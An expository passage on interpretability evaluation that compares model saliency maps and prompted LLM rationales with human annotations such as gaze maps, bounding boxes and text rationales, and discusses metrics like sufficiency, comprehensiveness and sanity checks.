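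Where people look seems to depend on their task. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tracked the eyes of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Twenty-two of the people described each scene, while the other 27 picked a person in the picture and said what that person was paying attention to. The average gaze maps for the two tasks had a correlation of 0.66, so a map from one task is an imperfect substitute for a map from the other. Neither task is classification, and the results cannot show whether people and a classifier use the same evidence for a label.

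Christian and colleagues compared these fixations with the attention weights of four models that write captions for images. Two generated text with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words one at a time, and two with a transformer, the type behind most current language models. They divided each model's correlation with people by the average correlation between two people doing the same task. This ratio was 81% to 89% for the LSTM models and 47% to 74% for the transformers.

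These scores overstate how closely the models match people's gaze. The correlation between two people was only 0.27 for the social task and 0.25 for the description task, so even the best model had a correlation of about 0.24 with an individual's gaze. The LSTM models also spread their attention almost evenly over all 196 image patches, whereas people concentrated their gaze on the equivalent of 18 to 26. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the patches, so an almost flat attention map can still score well.

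Christian and colleagues suggest that diffuse maps may have an advantage because people explore a new picture before they know what to say about it. If so, some fixations are part of a search for evidence. An analyst who uses gaze as G should record it while people choose from the model's own labels. Even then, some marked regions will probably be places where people looked and found nothing useful.

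### Labelling features as core or spurious

Boxes, outlines, clicks and fixations record where the evidence is without identifying it. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) makes a similar criticism of saliency maps, which show the image regions a model relies on but not the features it detects there. For the sheep photographs, Bach and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the texture of the wool and the deep network on the animal's contour, although both features lie within the same box.

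*Salient ImageNet* (2021) had people judge visual features instead of marking regions. The researchers took five neural features for each category from a trained network. Each is a signal inside the network that responds to some visual attribute, such as a texture or part of an object. Workers on Mechanical Turk decided whether each attribute was core to the category or spurious. Heatmaps of where the feature responded then served as the masks for individual images.

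The original study covered 232 categories. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added the other 768, for a total of 5,000 category-feature pairs. Workers judged 4,370 core and 630 spurious. At least one of the five features was spurious in 357 categories, and all five were spurious in 15.

These labels directly record whether a model should rely on a feature, whereas a box only implies that it should rely on the object. Applying one judgement to many images also reduces annotation work, but the judgement may not hold for all of them. When the researchers checked whether features still highlighted the same attribute across a larger set of images, 96% of the core pairs and 87% of the spurious pairs passed. About one in eight spurious labels would be unreliable as a mask.

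The method can also miss shortcuts. Workers judged only features that one network had learned, five per category, so a different model may rely on something that nobody has labelled. A network also produced the masks, so a model's saliency map may match a core mask partly because two networks respond to the same region. The mask's exact shape doesn't show where a person would outline the feature. People only judged whether each feature was core to the category, and that judgment, like any norm, may not suit every use of the model.

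### Choosing an annotation

| Annotation | What people did | Cost | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | Drew the smallest rectangle around the visible object | About 7 seconds to draw by extreme clicking; 42 with ImageNet's method, including checks | Does the model rely on the object or its surroundings? |
| Outline | Traced the object's edge | More work than a box, unless a program helps | The same question, for thin, slanted or irregular objects |
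| Clicktionary map | Revealed parts until another person named the object | About 2.5 to 8 minutes of people's time per image | Does the model rely on parts that are enough for a person? |
| ClickMe map | Painted informative parts for a network to recognise | Up to 7 seconds per map | Across many images, does the model favour the parts people consider informative? |
| Gaze map | Looked at the image, ideally while doing the model's task | Eye-tracking equipment and participants' time | Does the model favour the regions people inspect during that task? |
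| Core and spurious labels | Judged whether a visual feature belongs to the category | Five features to judge per category | Does the model rely on features people consider illegitimate? |

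## Text annotations: sentiment words and rationales

For text, G is a set of marked words, and datasets differ considerably in how the words were marked. In one set of beer reviews, annotators sorted sentences by topic. In a well-known set of film review sentences, annotators rated phrases, and researchers later turned the ratings into marks. In a third set, also of film reviews, annotators highlighted reasons for the review's verdict but were not asked to find every reason.

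### From reviews to marked words

Users of the site BeerAdvocate score each beer for look, smell, feel, taste and overall quality. *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (2012) used these scores to learn which sentences discuss which aspect. Its test set contains 994 reviews in which annotators assigned sentences to the aspects they cover. Other researchers then reused these assignments as evidence for the scores. *EDUCE* (2019), for example, calls them "gold rationales".

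The assignments record what a sentence is about, not why the reviewer gave a high or low score. "The aroma is wonderful" and "The aroma is awful" would get the same mark, much as a lesion gets the same outline whatever the diagnosis. The marks also include stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of". *EDUCE* describes a model that finds its own groups of words, called concepts, and bases its predictions on them. One concept had a precision of 97% for appearance, so almost everything it picked out was in sentences about appearance. But a concept that picked out only "the" and "is" from those sentences would have scored 100%.

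The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains short snippets from film reviews, each divided into nested phrases, from single words up to the whole snippet. Workers rated the sentiment of every phrase but did not mark rationales. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) used a rule to derive rationales from the ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, a phrase counts as evidence if its score is further from zero than that of any smaller phrase inside it. For example, if "not" scores 0, "funny" scores 1 and "not funny" scores −2, the rule marks "not funny".

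The rule uses only the distance from zero, so it can mark a negative phrase in a positive review. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe the procedure differently, as merging phrases with the same sentiment as the whole review, which would leave such phrases out. Anyone who uses these marks should check which version produced them.

For the longer film reviews, Zaidan and colleagues did ask annotators to highlight evidence, which roughly doubled the annotation time. Carton and colleagues report that the average review has 774 words and that the highlights cover 11% of them. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) gives 31% for the version of the dataset in ERASER. DeYoung and colleagues had collected new annotations for 200 of the reviews, which probably explains much of the difference. Two papers that compare a model with "the human rationales for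 film reviews" may therefore be using quite different highlights.

### One review, three annotations

In an invented 23-word review, someone who liked a beer overall writes, "The aroma is wonderful, with notes of orange and honey. It tastes flat and a bit sour. I would still buy it again." In the phrase ratings, also invented, people give "wonderful" a score of 2, "flat" and "sour" −1 each, "flat and a bit sour" −2, and "buy it again" 1. No other phrase gets a more extreme score than its parts.

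| Procedure | What people do | Words in G |
|---|---|---|
| BeerAdvocate, for aroma | Assign sentences to aspects | The whole first sentence (10 words, 5 of them stop words) |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rate every phrase; a rule picks the marks | "wonderful", "flat and a bit sour", "buy it again" (9 words) |
| Film reviews, adapted to beer | Highlight the most important reasons to buy the beer | Perhaps only "would still buy it again" (5 words) |

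If a model relies on "wonderful", "flat", "sour" and "buy", its overlap with the three annotations is 8%, 44% and 13%. The first figure is low partly because of the stop words and partly because "flat" and "sour" describe the taste. The third is low because the annotator stopped after one good reason. She would presumably have accepted "wonderful" as another but didn't need to mark it. She also had no way to mark "flat and a bit sour" as evidence against buying the beer, so those words have the same status in G as "notes of".

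The wording of instructions affects which words people mark, even when researchers ask directly for evidence. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, gave carefully selected workers 100 film review sentences and varied the instructions. When asked for words whose removal would lower their confidence in the sentiment, workers marked 21% of the words on average, and 10% of the marked words were stop words. When the researchers asked for the parts that support the sentiment and showed examples with long highlighted phrases, these figures rose to 45% and 28%. Workers agreed most when the instructions asked about removal. Showing examples did not increase agreement.

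The instructions can also change which saliency method seems closest to people. Chiang and Lee measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical marks, and used the best match among three workers for each sentence. With the same model and sentences, the integrated gradients method scored 0.47 and plain gradients 0.42 against the marks from the removal instructions. Against the marks from the long-phrase examples, integrated gradients fell to 0.34, below plain gradients at 0.41.

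### Testing the marks on a model

If people have marked the right words, a model that reads text as they do should be able to decide from those words and should struggle without them. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure this. Carton and colleagues define them so that high values are good for both. Let x be the whole text, ŷ the label that the model gives it, and p(ŷ | ...) the probability that the model gives to ŷ after reading whatever stands behind the bar:

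- Sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | G))
- Comprehensiveness = max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without G))

If a model is 90% confident in "positive" given the whole review, 70% given only the marked words and 60% given everything else, sufficiency is 0.8 and comprehensiveness is 0.3. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps both scores between 0 and 1. It also makes sufficiency 1 whenever the marked words make the model more confident than the whole text does, as the phrase "the greatest family-oriented" did in Kamp and colleagues' work.

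Carton and colleagues calculated both scores for human rationales in six datasets. Three involve classifying a single text: the Stanford snippets, the film reviews, and WikiAttack, a collection of comments by Wikipedia editors labelled for personal attacks. The other three involve comparing a text with a question or claim. The researchers trained four types of model on each dataset: logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence from the input; a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees; an LSTM; and RoBERTa, a transformer already trained on a large amount of text.

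Human rationales often scored poorly. For RoBERTa, the most accurate model, comprehensiveness was only 0.3 to 0.5. In five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests. Taken at face value, this would mean the less accurate models are better at classifying text from the evidence people mark.

#### Why a low score is hard to interpret

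Some low scores come from incomplete annotations. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the annotator marked the release date but not the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In a Wikipedia comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one. Sufficiency was 1, but comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the other insult was enough for the model's prediction.

In other cases the model is at fault. In one example, a man sits on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying down" on it in the second. The annotator marked "sits" and "laying", which are all a person needs to see the contradiction. Sufficiency was 0.002, which Carton and colleagues attribute to the model not having learned the rule that people would expect. The score is about as low as for the album, so someone has to read the examples to find out what went wrong.

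To test the effect of training on whole texts, Carton and colleagues trained one RoBERTa model on human rationales alone and another on whole texts, then had both classify new examples from the rationales. The model trained on rationales was more accurate in four of the six datasets, though the improvement was significant in only one. Some low sufficiency scores therefore probably reflect unfamiliar input rather than missing evidence. Sufficiency is also a poor guide to accuracy. In MultiRC, the reading comprehension dataset, sufficiency was 0.85, yet the model trained on whole texts classified more examples correctly from the marked sentences than from the whole passage.

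To find out why the scores are low, the researchers also removed growing shares of the marked words from G at random. In all three classification datasets, and especially in the film reviews, sufficiency fell slowly, so the remaining marked words were usually still enough. Comprehensiveness fell quickly, so the removed words were useful evidence by themselves. This pattern suggests that the marks are redundant. If many of the marked words had been irrelevant, removing them from G would have made little difference to either score.

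### Correcting for a model's default answer

A classifier makes a prediction even for an empty text. Logistic regression may be 60% confident that a review is positive and 50% confident when given no text. Unless the marked words suggest a negative review, keeping only those words can lower its confidence by at most 10 points, so sufficiency will be at least 0.9 whichever words people mark. Confidence can fall further when a model starts out more confident, so sufficiency can be lower.

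Carton and colleagues therefore compare the scores with the model's output on empty input. Leaving aside cases where a score would fall outside the range from 0 to 1, their corrections amount to this:

- Corrected sufficiency = (p(ŷ | G) − p(ŷ | nothing)) / (p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | nothing))
- Corrected comprehensiveness = (p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without G)) / (p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | nothing))

A model gains confidence from reading the whole text, and corrected sufficiency is the share of that gain it gets from the marked words alone. Suppose the model described above reaches 55% confidence on the marked words. Its sufficiency is 0.95 before the correction and 0.5 after it. A stronger model might have 50% confidence with no text, 79% with the marked words and 99% with the whole review. Its sufficiency is 0.80 before the correction and 0.59 after it, so the correction reverses the ranking of the two models.

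In the six datasets, the correction removed the weaker models' general advantage. Logistic regression on the Stanford snippets was one exception and still scored very high. Its confidence was often only 50% to 70%, so the correction divided by a small number, and small changes in the model's output could produce large scores.

The correction matters most for labels that mean something is absent. In WikiAttack, annotators highlighted personal attacks, marking 35% of the words in comments that contain an attack and less than 5% in the others, because a harmless comment has nothing to highlight. One unmarked comment reads "makes sense . have a good one ." Before the correction, its sufficiency was 0.971, because RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even for an empty text. After the correction, the score is 0, because an empty rationale gives the model no more information than an empty text.

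This correction gives a sensible score, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about which words a model should rely on. If G is empty, the overlap with any model that relies on at least one word is zero, however well the model works. A person has to read the whole comment to know that it contains no attack, so marking all of it would be just as defensible as marking nothing, but it wouldn't identify those words either.

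Even a corrected score measures only how a model responds to the words people marked. Testing whether people use those words requires human readers. Jain and colleagues had three workers classify each of 100 film reviews from the marked words alone, and the majority verdict was right 99% of the time. The marked words were therefore enough for people to classify nearly all the reviews. But when workers saw a random passage of similar length, they were still right 84% of the time, and with randomly scattered words 65% of the time. A film critic's opinion tends to show throughout a review, so the marked words are only some of those that a reader could use. These results also don't show which words influenced the original annotators, who may have been wrong about their own reasons.

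### When annotators mark different words

People can agree on a label while marking different evidence for it. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) collected at least ten annotations for each of 122 pairs of sentences. Annotators judged whether the second sentence was true given the first, explained their answer in writing, and highlighted the most important words. The researchers measured agreement on the highlights with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It averaged 0.22 overall and only 0.25 to 0.31 among people who had chosen the same answer.

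Annotators seem to find it no easier to agree on highlights for sentiment. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Sullivan and colleagues in which agreement was close to 1 for the sentiment label but 0.3 for the highlights.

Annotators can also highlight the same words but choose different labels. In one pair, the first sentence mentions a metaphor and the second a simile. Three annotators highlighted only these two words, but each chose a different label because they disagreed about whether a metaphor is a kind of simile. A model could rely on the same two words as all three annotators and still disagree with two of them about the label.

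Some of the disagreement between annotators is noise. In their written explanations, people mentioned on average only 57% of the words they had highlighted, and many had dragged the cursor across whole clauses. According to Jiang and colleagues, Sullivan's team got better agreement by making annotators click on each word. Low agreement may therefore reflect the interface as well as real differences in what people consider important.

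#### Majority votes and graded marks

When several people have marked a text, researchers usually keep the words that a majority chose. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, examine what this loses in hate speech detection. In one of their examples, a post about immigration, two annotators chose the label "hate speech" and marked six and five words respectively. The third chose "offensive" and marked eight, including "idiot", which the others did not mark. The majority vote keeps the same six words as the first annotator and drops "idiot". The union of all marks has nine words. A graded rationale scores each word by the share of annotators who marked it, so "idiot" scores one third.

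The graded version keeps more information, but it also mixes evidence for two labels. "Idiot" is good evidence that a post is offensive and weaker evidence that it is hate speech. A model that predicts "hate speech" without relying on "idiot" may still rely on the same words as the people who chose that label.

Muscato and colleagues used HateXplain, which has about 20,000 English posts with three annotators each, and HateBRXplain, which has about 7,000 Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians with two expert annotators each. Agreement on the marked words, again measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 for the English posts and 0.62 for the Portuguese comments. On the English posts, people agreed slightly less about the label (0.42) than about the words, unlike in the sentiment study. People seem to disagree more about the label in some tasks and more about the evidence in others.

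The researchers then trained models on four versions of the marks: the majority vote, the union, a random selection and the graded shares. They compared the models' attention weights with the human marks on three measures of plausibility. One is based on overlap, one combines the share of human-marked words that the model picked with the share of the model's picks that people had marked, and one uses the model's ranking of words without a cut-off.

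They conclude that graded and other softer versions generally do better, but the results are mixed. On the Portuguese comments, a model trained on majority votes was best on all three measures. Its overlap score was 0.716, while no model trained on graded marks exceeded 0.465. On the English posts, a model trained on graded marks was best on two measures. On the ranking measure, it scored 0.798, against 0.753 for the best majority-vote model. The best overlap score there, 0.557, came from a model trained on the random selection. Each model was trained with a single random seed, so small differences like this one may be due to chance. Plausibly, a majority vote loses little information unless annotators often disagree.

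#### Who the annotators are

A majority also depends on who the annotators are. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite research in which annotators' demographic attributes predicted differences in their annotations, and other work in which annotators often judged African-American English to be disproportionately offensive. In a related study, 82% of the annotators were white. These findings mainly concern labels. They give reason to expect that groups also differ in the words they mark, but they do not measure that difference. People from two groups could agree that a post is offensive while marking different words.

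Small pools of annotators cause a similar problem. For e-SNLI, a large dataset in which people explain how two sentences relate, workers wrote an average of 860 explanations each. Some patterns in such a dataset may therefore reflect the habits of a few busy workers rather than how people generally reason.

Records of reading behaviour might avoid some of these problems, but a "human attention map" is not always such a record. Sen and colleagues used the term for review annotations in which people selected every word that suggested the verdict. Like ordinary rationales, these maps show which words annotators considered relevant, not where they looked.

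### What to ask annotators for

Whether annotators should mark all the evidence or just enough to decide on a label depends on the comparison. Marking just enough is fine for testing whether people can decide from the marked words, but it is a poor basis for an overlap score. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting complete marks if the model's explanations are supposed to be complete, since the two will otherwise differ by design. They also warn against guessing from a dataset's description whether its marks are complete. For example, Carton and colleagues expected the e-SNLI marks to be complete, but under the dataset's guidelines, a single piece of evidence was enough for some answers.

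Annotators can be asked to mark the words whose removal would make them less confident in the label. This produces short and fairly consistent marks, but it can miss redundant evidence. If a review calls a film "great" twice, removing either word changes little, so a careful annotator might mark neither. Asking for every word or phrase that would support the label if the rest of the text were missing is a better way to collect all the evidence.

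Single words and short phrases suit sentiment, where a word like "dreary" is evidence by itself. Whole sentences are better when the evidence depends on how several statements fit together, as in MultiRC. If only whole sentences are marked, an analyst can group the model's salient words by sentence before comparing them with G, so that the model isn't penalized for ignoring words like "the".

Each text needs several annotators, and the dataset should keep their marks separate so that users can combine them by majority, by union or as the share of annotators who marked each word. The person who labels a text should also mark it, because someone justifying another person's label may have to guess. Jiang and colleagues found that the variety of words in written explanations levelled off after about five explanations per label. That is only a rough guide for highlights, but it suggests that one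 or two annotators are too few for a subjective task.

Annotators should also be able to mark counter-evidence separately, perhaps in another colour. In the beer review, this would distinguish "flat and a bit sour", which a good model uses even when it predicts "positive", from "notes of", which it can ignore. Wiegreffe and Marasović make the related suggestion of collecting explanations for labels other than the correct one.

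Finally, annotators need a way to say there is nothing to mark. Chiang and Lee rejected empty annotations to catch careless workers, and this rule works for sentences with a clear sentiment. For a label like "no attack", it would force people to mark words even when none of them are evidence for the label.

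## Finding the features the model relies on

The salient set, S, depends on the saliency method, because methods define importance differently. For example, suppose a toy network recognises a dog in a photograph from the visibility of its face (a) and body (b), each ranging from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible). The network's output is F(a, b) = min(1, a + b), so either region alone is enough for the maximum score of 1. Both regions are fully visible in this photograph.

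### Plain gradients

The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the model's output F changes when feature xᵢ, such as a pixel in a given image, changes slightly and all other features stay the same.

In the toy network, both gradients are zero. Since a + b is 2, dimming the face slightly leaves the output at 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a one-feature version of this function to show that a gradient can be zero for the feature that produced the output. The zero correctly describes the effect of a slight change, but it doesn't explain why the photograph got its label, which is what an analyst usually wants to know.

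### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in small steps, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the toy network, the baseline hides both regions. Both gradients are 1 on the first half of the path, where a + b is below 1, and 0 on the second half. Each region therefore gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for almost any network.

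The baseline affects the scores. If the baseline is a black image, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so a perfectly black hockey puck gets a score of zero no matter how much the network relies on it.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies a list of desirable axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path from baseline to input in advance, and other reasonable methods give different scores. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of two features, with values 1 and 3 and baselines of 0, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the feature with value 1. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the features could change from their baseline values, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring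 one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

### LIME

LIME needs only the model's outputs. For the photographs in *Shared Interest*, Boggust and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions of similar pixels.
2. Make 1,000 copies with different regions hidden, and record the model's output for each.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which regions are visible.

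The last step chooses the coefficients w that minimise

Σₖ πₖ (f(zₖ) − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼzₖⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

Here zₖⱼ is 1 if region j is visible in copy k and 0 otherwise, πₖ is the weight of copy k, and λ sets the strength of a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. The score of region j is wⱼ, which is roughly how much showing the region raises the output across the altered copies.

The toy photograph has only four possible copies, with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1. With equal weights and no penalty, each region gets a score of 0.5, and w₀ is 0.25. The linear model therefore predicts 1.25 for the full photograph, but the real output is 1. The prediction is wrong because a sum of separate effects cannot represent "either region is enough". *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, lists this as a general limitation of LIME, whose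 scores often don't add up to the model's output. SHAP, a related method based on Shapley values, avoids this problem, but the computation needed to calculate those values exactly grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for a small set of features that is enough for the model's decision by itself. They require f(x_S) ≥ τ, where τ is a chosen threshold and x_S is the input with every feature outside S replaced by its average value. Trying every subset would take too long, so they use a shortcut:

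1. Mask the feature whose loss lowers the output least. Repeat until nothing is left, and record the order.
2. Restore features in reverse order until the output reaches τ. The restored features are one sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset and start again with the remaining features. Stop when they can no longer reach τ together.

With τ = 0.85, the toy network has two sufficient subsets, the face and the body. Unlike the other three methods, this one shows that either region alone would have been enough. In one beer review, Carter and colleagues found three separate subsets that each supported a high aroma score.

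The search guarantees only that removing any single feature from a subset would take the output below τ, so the subset is not always the smallest possible. The search is also slow. For a 200-word review, the first round of masking alone takes 20,100 runs of the model. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) describes a faster version for large photographs, which uses gradients to mask many pixels at a time. Its subsets are still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

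Carter and colleagues also took the top-scoring words from integrated gradients and LIME, keeping as many words as their own method had selected. The network's output on those words often fell far below the threshold. The ten most important words can therefore be quite different from ten words that are enough to reach the threshold. The scores could still be right, because words that matter individually are not always enough together.

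### Turning scores into a set

Sufficient input subsets are already sets. The other methods produce scores, and the cut-off can affect S as much as the method does.

Boggust and colleagues kept LIME's five highest-scoring regions. Because regions differ in size, the number of pixels kept can vary. If the model relied almost entirely on one region, S would still contain four others, provided their scores were above zero.

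For plain gradients, they took absolute values and kept pixels more than one standard deviation above the image's mean. The size of S depends on how the scores are distributed. If 10 of a picture's 100 pixels have a score of 1 and the rest have 0, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the cut-off is 0.4 and S contains those 10 pixels. If 60 pixels have a score of 1, the cut-off rises to 1.09 and S is empty. This rule never selects more than half the pixels, so S cannot cover an object that fills the frame. Multiplying every gradient by 100 would leave S unchanged, so S doesn't show whether the output was sensitive to anything in the picture.

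For the beer reviews, Boggust and colleagues reused networks and saliency results from Carter and colleagues. These networks predict ratings, so for a positive review, "85% confidence" means a predicted rating of at least 0.85. One word such as "amazing" may be enough to reach that rating, while a milder review may need dozens. The words in S are sufficient by construction, but the rule can leave out redundant evidence, as annotators do when they mark only enough to justify a label.

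The words in S can also include evidence against the prediction. The network represents each word as 100 numbers, and integrated gradients scores each number separately. Carter and colleagues added up the absolute values of these scores to get one score per word, so a word's score doesn't show whether it raised or lowered the rating.

An analyst could instead keep a fixed share of the pixels, but S would then be the same size for a distant dog as for a close-up. Keeping as many pixels as G contains makes the sets easier to compare, but the size of S then reflects the annotation rather than the model. Because the size of S limits the possible overlap scores, Boggust and colleagues advise comparing scores only when they use the same cut-off rule.

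### Maps that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

Plain gradients gave substantially different maps for a random network than for a trained one. So did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to highlight whole regions. But Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, gave almost the same map for both. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using the model. Because objects have edges, such a map could overlap well with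 human annotations whatever the model relied on.

Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised much of the network, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. With the signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. A likely explanation is that each score includes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline, bright pixels tend to get large scores even when the weights are random. Taking absolute values may therefore discard much of the map's information about the network.

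Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

These tests can rule out a method for a particular use, but they cannot show that it is accurate. A map that highlighted the least important pixels would also change when the weights did. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a new kind of image network and takes the large change in its maps as a sign that they show what the model relies on, but the test cannot establish that. A failed test isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed.

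*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if helmets and snowmobiles nearly always appear together, two equally accurate networks might differ in which they rely on more. A ranking that is faithful to each network would then differ between them, so it wouldn't be stable. Using the same ranking for both would be wrong about one of them, and leaving the two features unranked would make the ranking incomplete. The result matters most for claims about what networks trained on a given dataset generally rely on. Someone auditing a single trained network can give up stability across networks and still hope for a faithful ranking.

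### Why people's marks cannot validate a map

Choosing the saliency method whose maps best match human annotations is circular, as Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. It assumes that the model reasons as people do, which is what the analyst set out to test. If a map disagrees with the annotations, the map may be wrong, or it may accurately show that the model relies on strange evidence, and the comparison doesn't show which.

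Ju and colleagues describe a model that relies on strange evidence. They trained BERT, a transformer language model, on RACE, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about reading passages, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. When they replaced the questions with empty text, the model still gave its original answer in 64.0% of cases (68.4% where that answer had been right and 55.4% where it had been wrong). In most of these cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

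People would mark the question as essential, but a faithful map of this model might often give it little weight, and so would score poorly against the human marks. The experiment shows that a model can give the same answer without evidence people consider essential. It doesn't show that the model ignores questions, since removing them changed its answer in more than a third of cases. Even where the answer stayed the same, the model may have used the question when it was present and other evidence when it was missing, much as the toy network can use either the face or the body.

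### Testing the map by changing the input

Researchers can test the saliency method on the model before looking at the human annotations. They can use comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests, which don't assume that the model resembles people.

When researchers test a saliency method by changing the features it ranks highest, the result depends on how they change them. Ju and colleagues compared three saliency methods on sentences from film reviews. Leave-one-out scores a word by deleting it, Marg considers likely replacements for the word, and HEDGE replaces the surrounding words with padding. The researchers changed the words each method ranked highest and measured the average fall in the model's probability for its original answer. When they deleted the words, leave-one-out did best, with a fall of 0.541 against 0.477 for Marg. When they replaced the words with plausible alternatives,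 Marg did best, with 0.391 against 0.378 for leave-one-out. HEDGE came last on both tests but did best on another that the researchers designed around padding.

Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests should not be used to rank saliency methods. This is a good reason to distrust small differences on a single test, but interventions are still more informative than human marks. If deleting "wonderful" changes the prediction, the prediction depended on the word being there. The harder problem, which Sundararajan and colleagues also raise, is that the output may fall because the altered input is unfamiliar, not because it has lost evidence. Comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size helps separate these explanations.

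In practice, an analyst can check a map in this order:

1. Randomise the model's weights, and reject the method if its maps hardly change.
2. Fix the cut-off, because the comparison with people will use S and not the raw scores.
3. Remove S from each input, then remove random sets of the same size and a similar shape from the original. Removing S should change the output more.
4. Keep only S, and check whether the model makes the same decision.
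5. Repeat the removals in at least one other way, such as blurring as well as masking, or replacing words as well as deleting them.
6. Compare S with G only after settling on a method.

If the method passes, a low overlap is much better evidence that the model and the annotators rely on different features. A stricter check uses a model with a planted shortcut, so the analyst knows which features the map should highlight.

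### Asking a language model for its evidence

Researchers can also ask a language model, after it classifies a text, to list the words that led to its answer. This "prompted" rationale is itself generated text and may not match what influenced the label. An "attributed" rationale comes from a saliency method. Two studies that began in 2024 reached apparently opposite conclusions about which kind is more faithful.

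In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) masked the words in each rationale and counted how often the model's label changed. This test was of little use before extra training, because some of the models gave the same label to most inputs. For two models, masking the entire text changed less than 2% of the labels on a dataset of sentence pairs. The researchers therefore trained three open models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, on each of three datasets. Masking the words chosen by the best attribution method then changed more labels than masking those chosen by prompting, in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

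For Llama 3 on the sentence pairs, the prompted words were worse than random words at identifying what the label depended on. Masking the prompted words changed 22% of the labels, while masking the same number of random words changed 28%. Masking the words with the highest gradient-times-input scores changed 46%, and masking the words that people had marked changed 51%.

On short biographies labelled by medical profession, the words Llama 3 picked when prompted agreed better with human marks than the words picked by multiplying gradients by the input, scoring 60 out of 100 against 47. Yet masking the prompted words changed slightly fewer labels, 16% against 19%. That gap is only a few texts, since there were about a hundred biographies, but there is no sign that the prompted words were more faithful to the model.

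Brandl and Eberle (2024) later extended their study, *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, to newer models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They did not train the models on the tasks, and they asked for a rationale only when the answer was correct. On film reviews and news articles about forced labour, masking the words the model gave as its rationale lowered its preference for the correct answer at least as quickly as masking the words people had marked. Masking the words chosen by attribution generally lowered that preference less at first.

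Much of this advantage may come from the order in which Brandl and Eberle masked the words. A prompted rationale has no ranking, so they repeatedly searched it for the words whose removal had the largest effect. They masked the attributed words in order of their scores. When they masked the prompted words in random order, the effect was weaker. Their result shows that prompted rationales contain influential words, but not that a model can identify which of those words mattered most.

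They also found that attribution often gives high scores to tokens (the units a model divides text into) that carry no evidence, such as the marker for the start of the text. A high score for this marker isn't necessarily wrong, because the model may need it to process the text. But people would never mark it as evidence, so it would count against the model in any comparison with G. An analyst should therefore restrict the scores to the text being classified before applying a cut-off.

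The two studies used different tasks, training and measures, so they don't show which kind of rationale is generally better. The open models they tested have at most 12 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at reporting their evidence.

#### When the model's internals are closed

Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, which many companies do not provide. Fayyaz and colleagues could therefore obtain only prompted rationales from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's rationales matched the human marks more closely than any other model's, but the researchers reported no masking results for either model, so the faithfulness of these rationales was untested.

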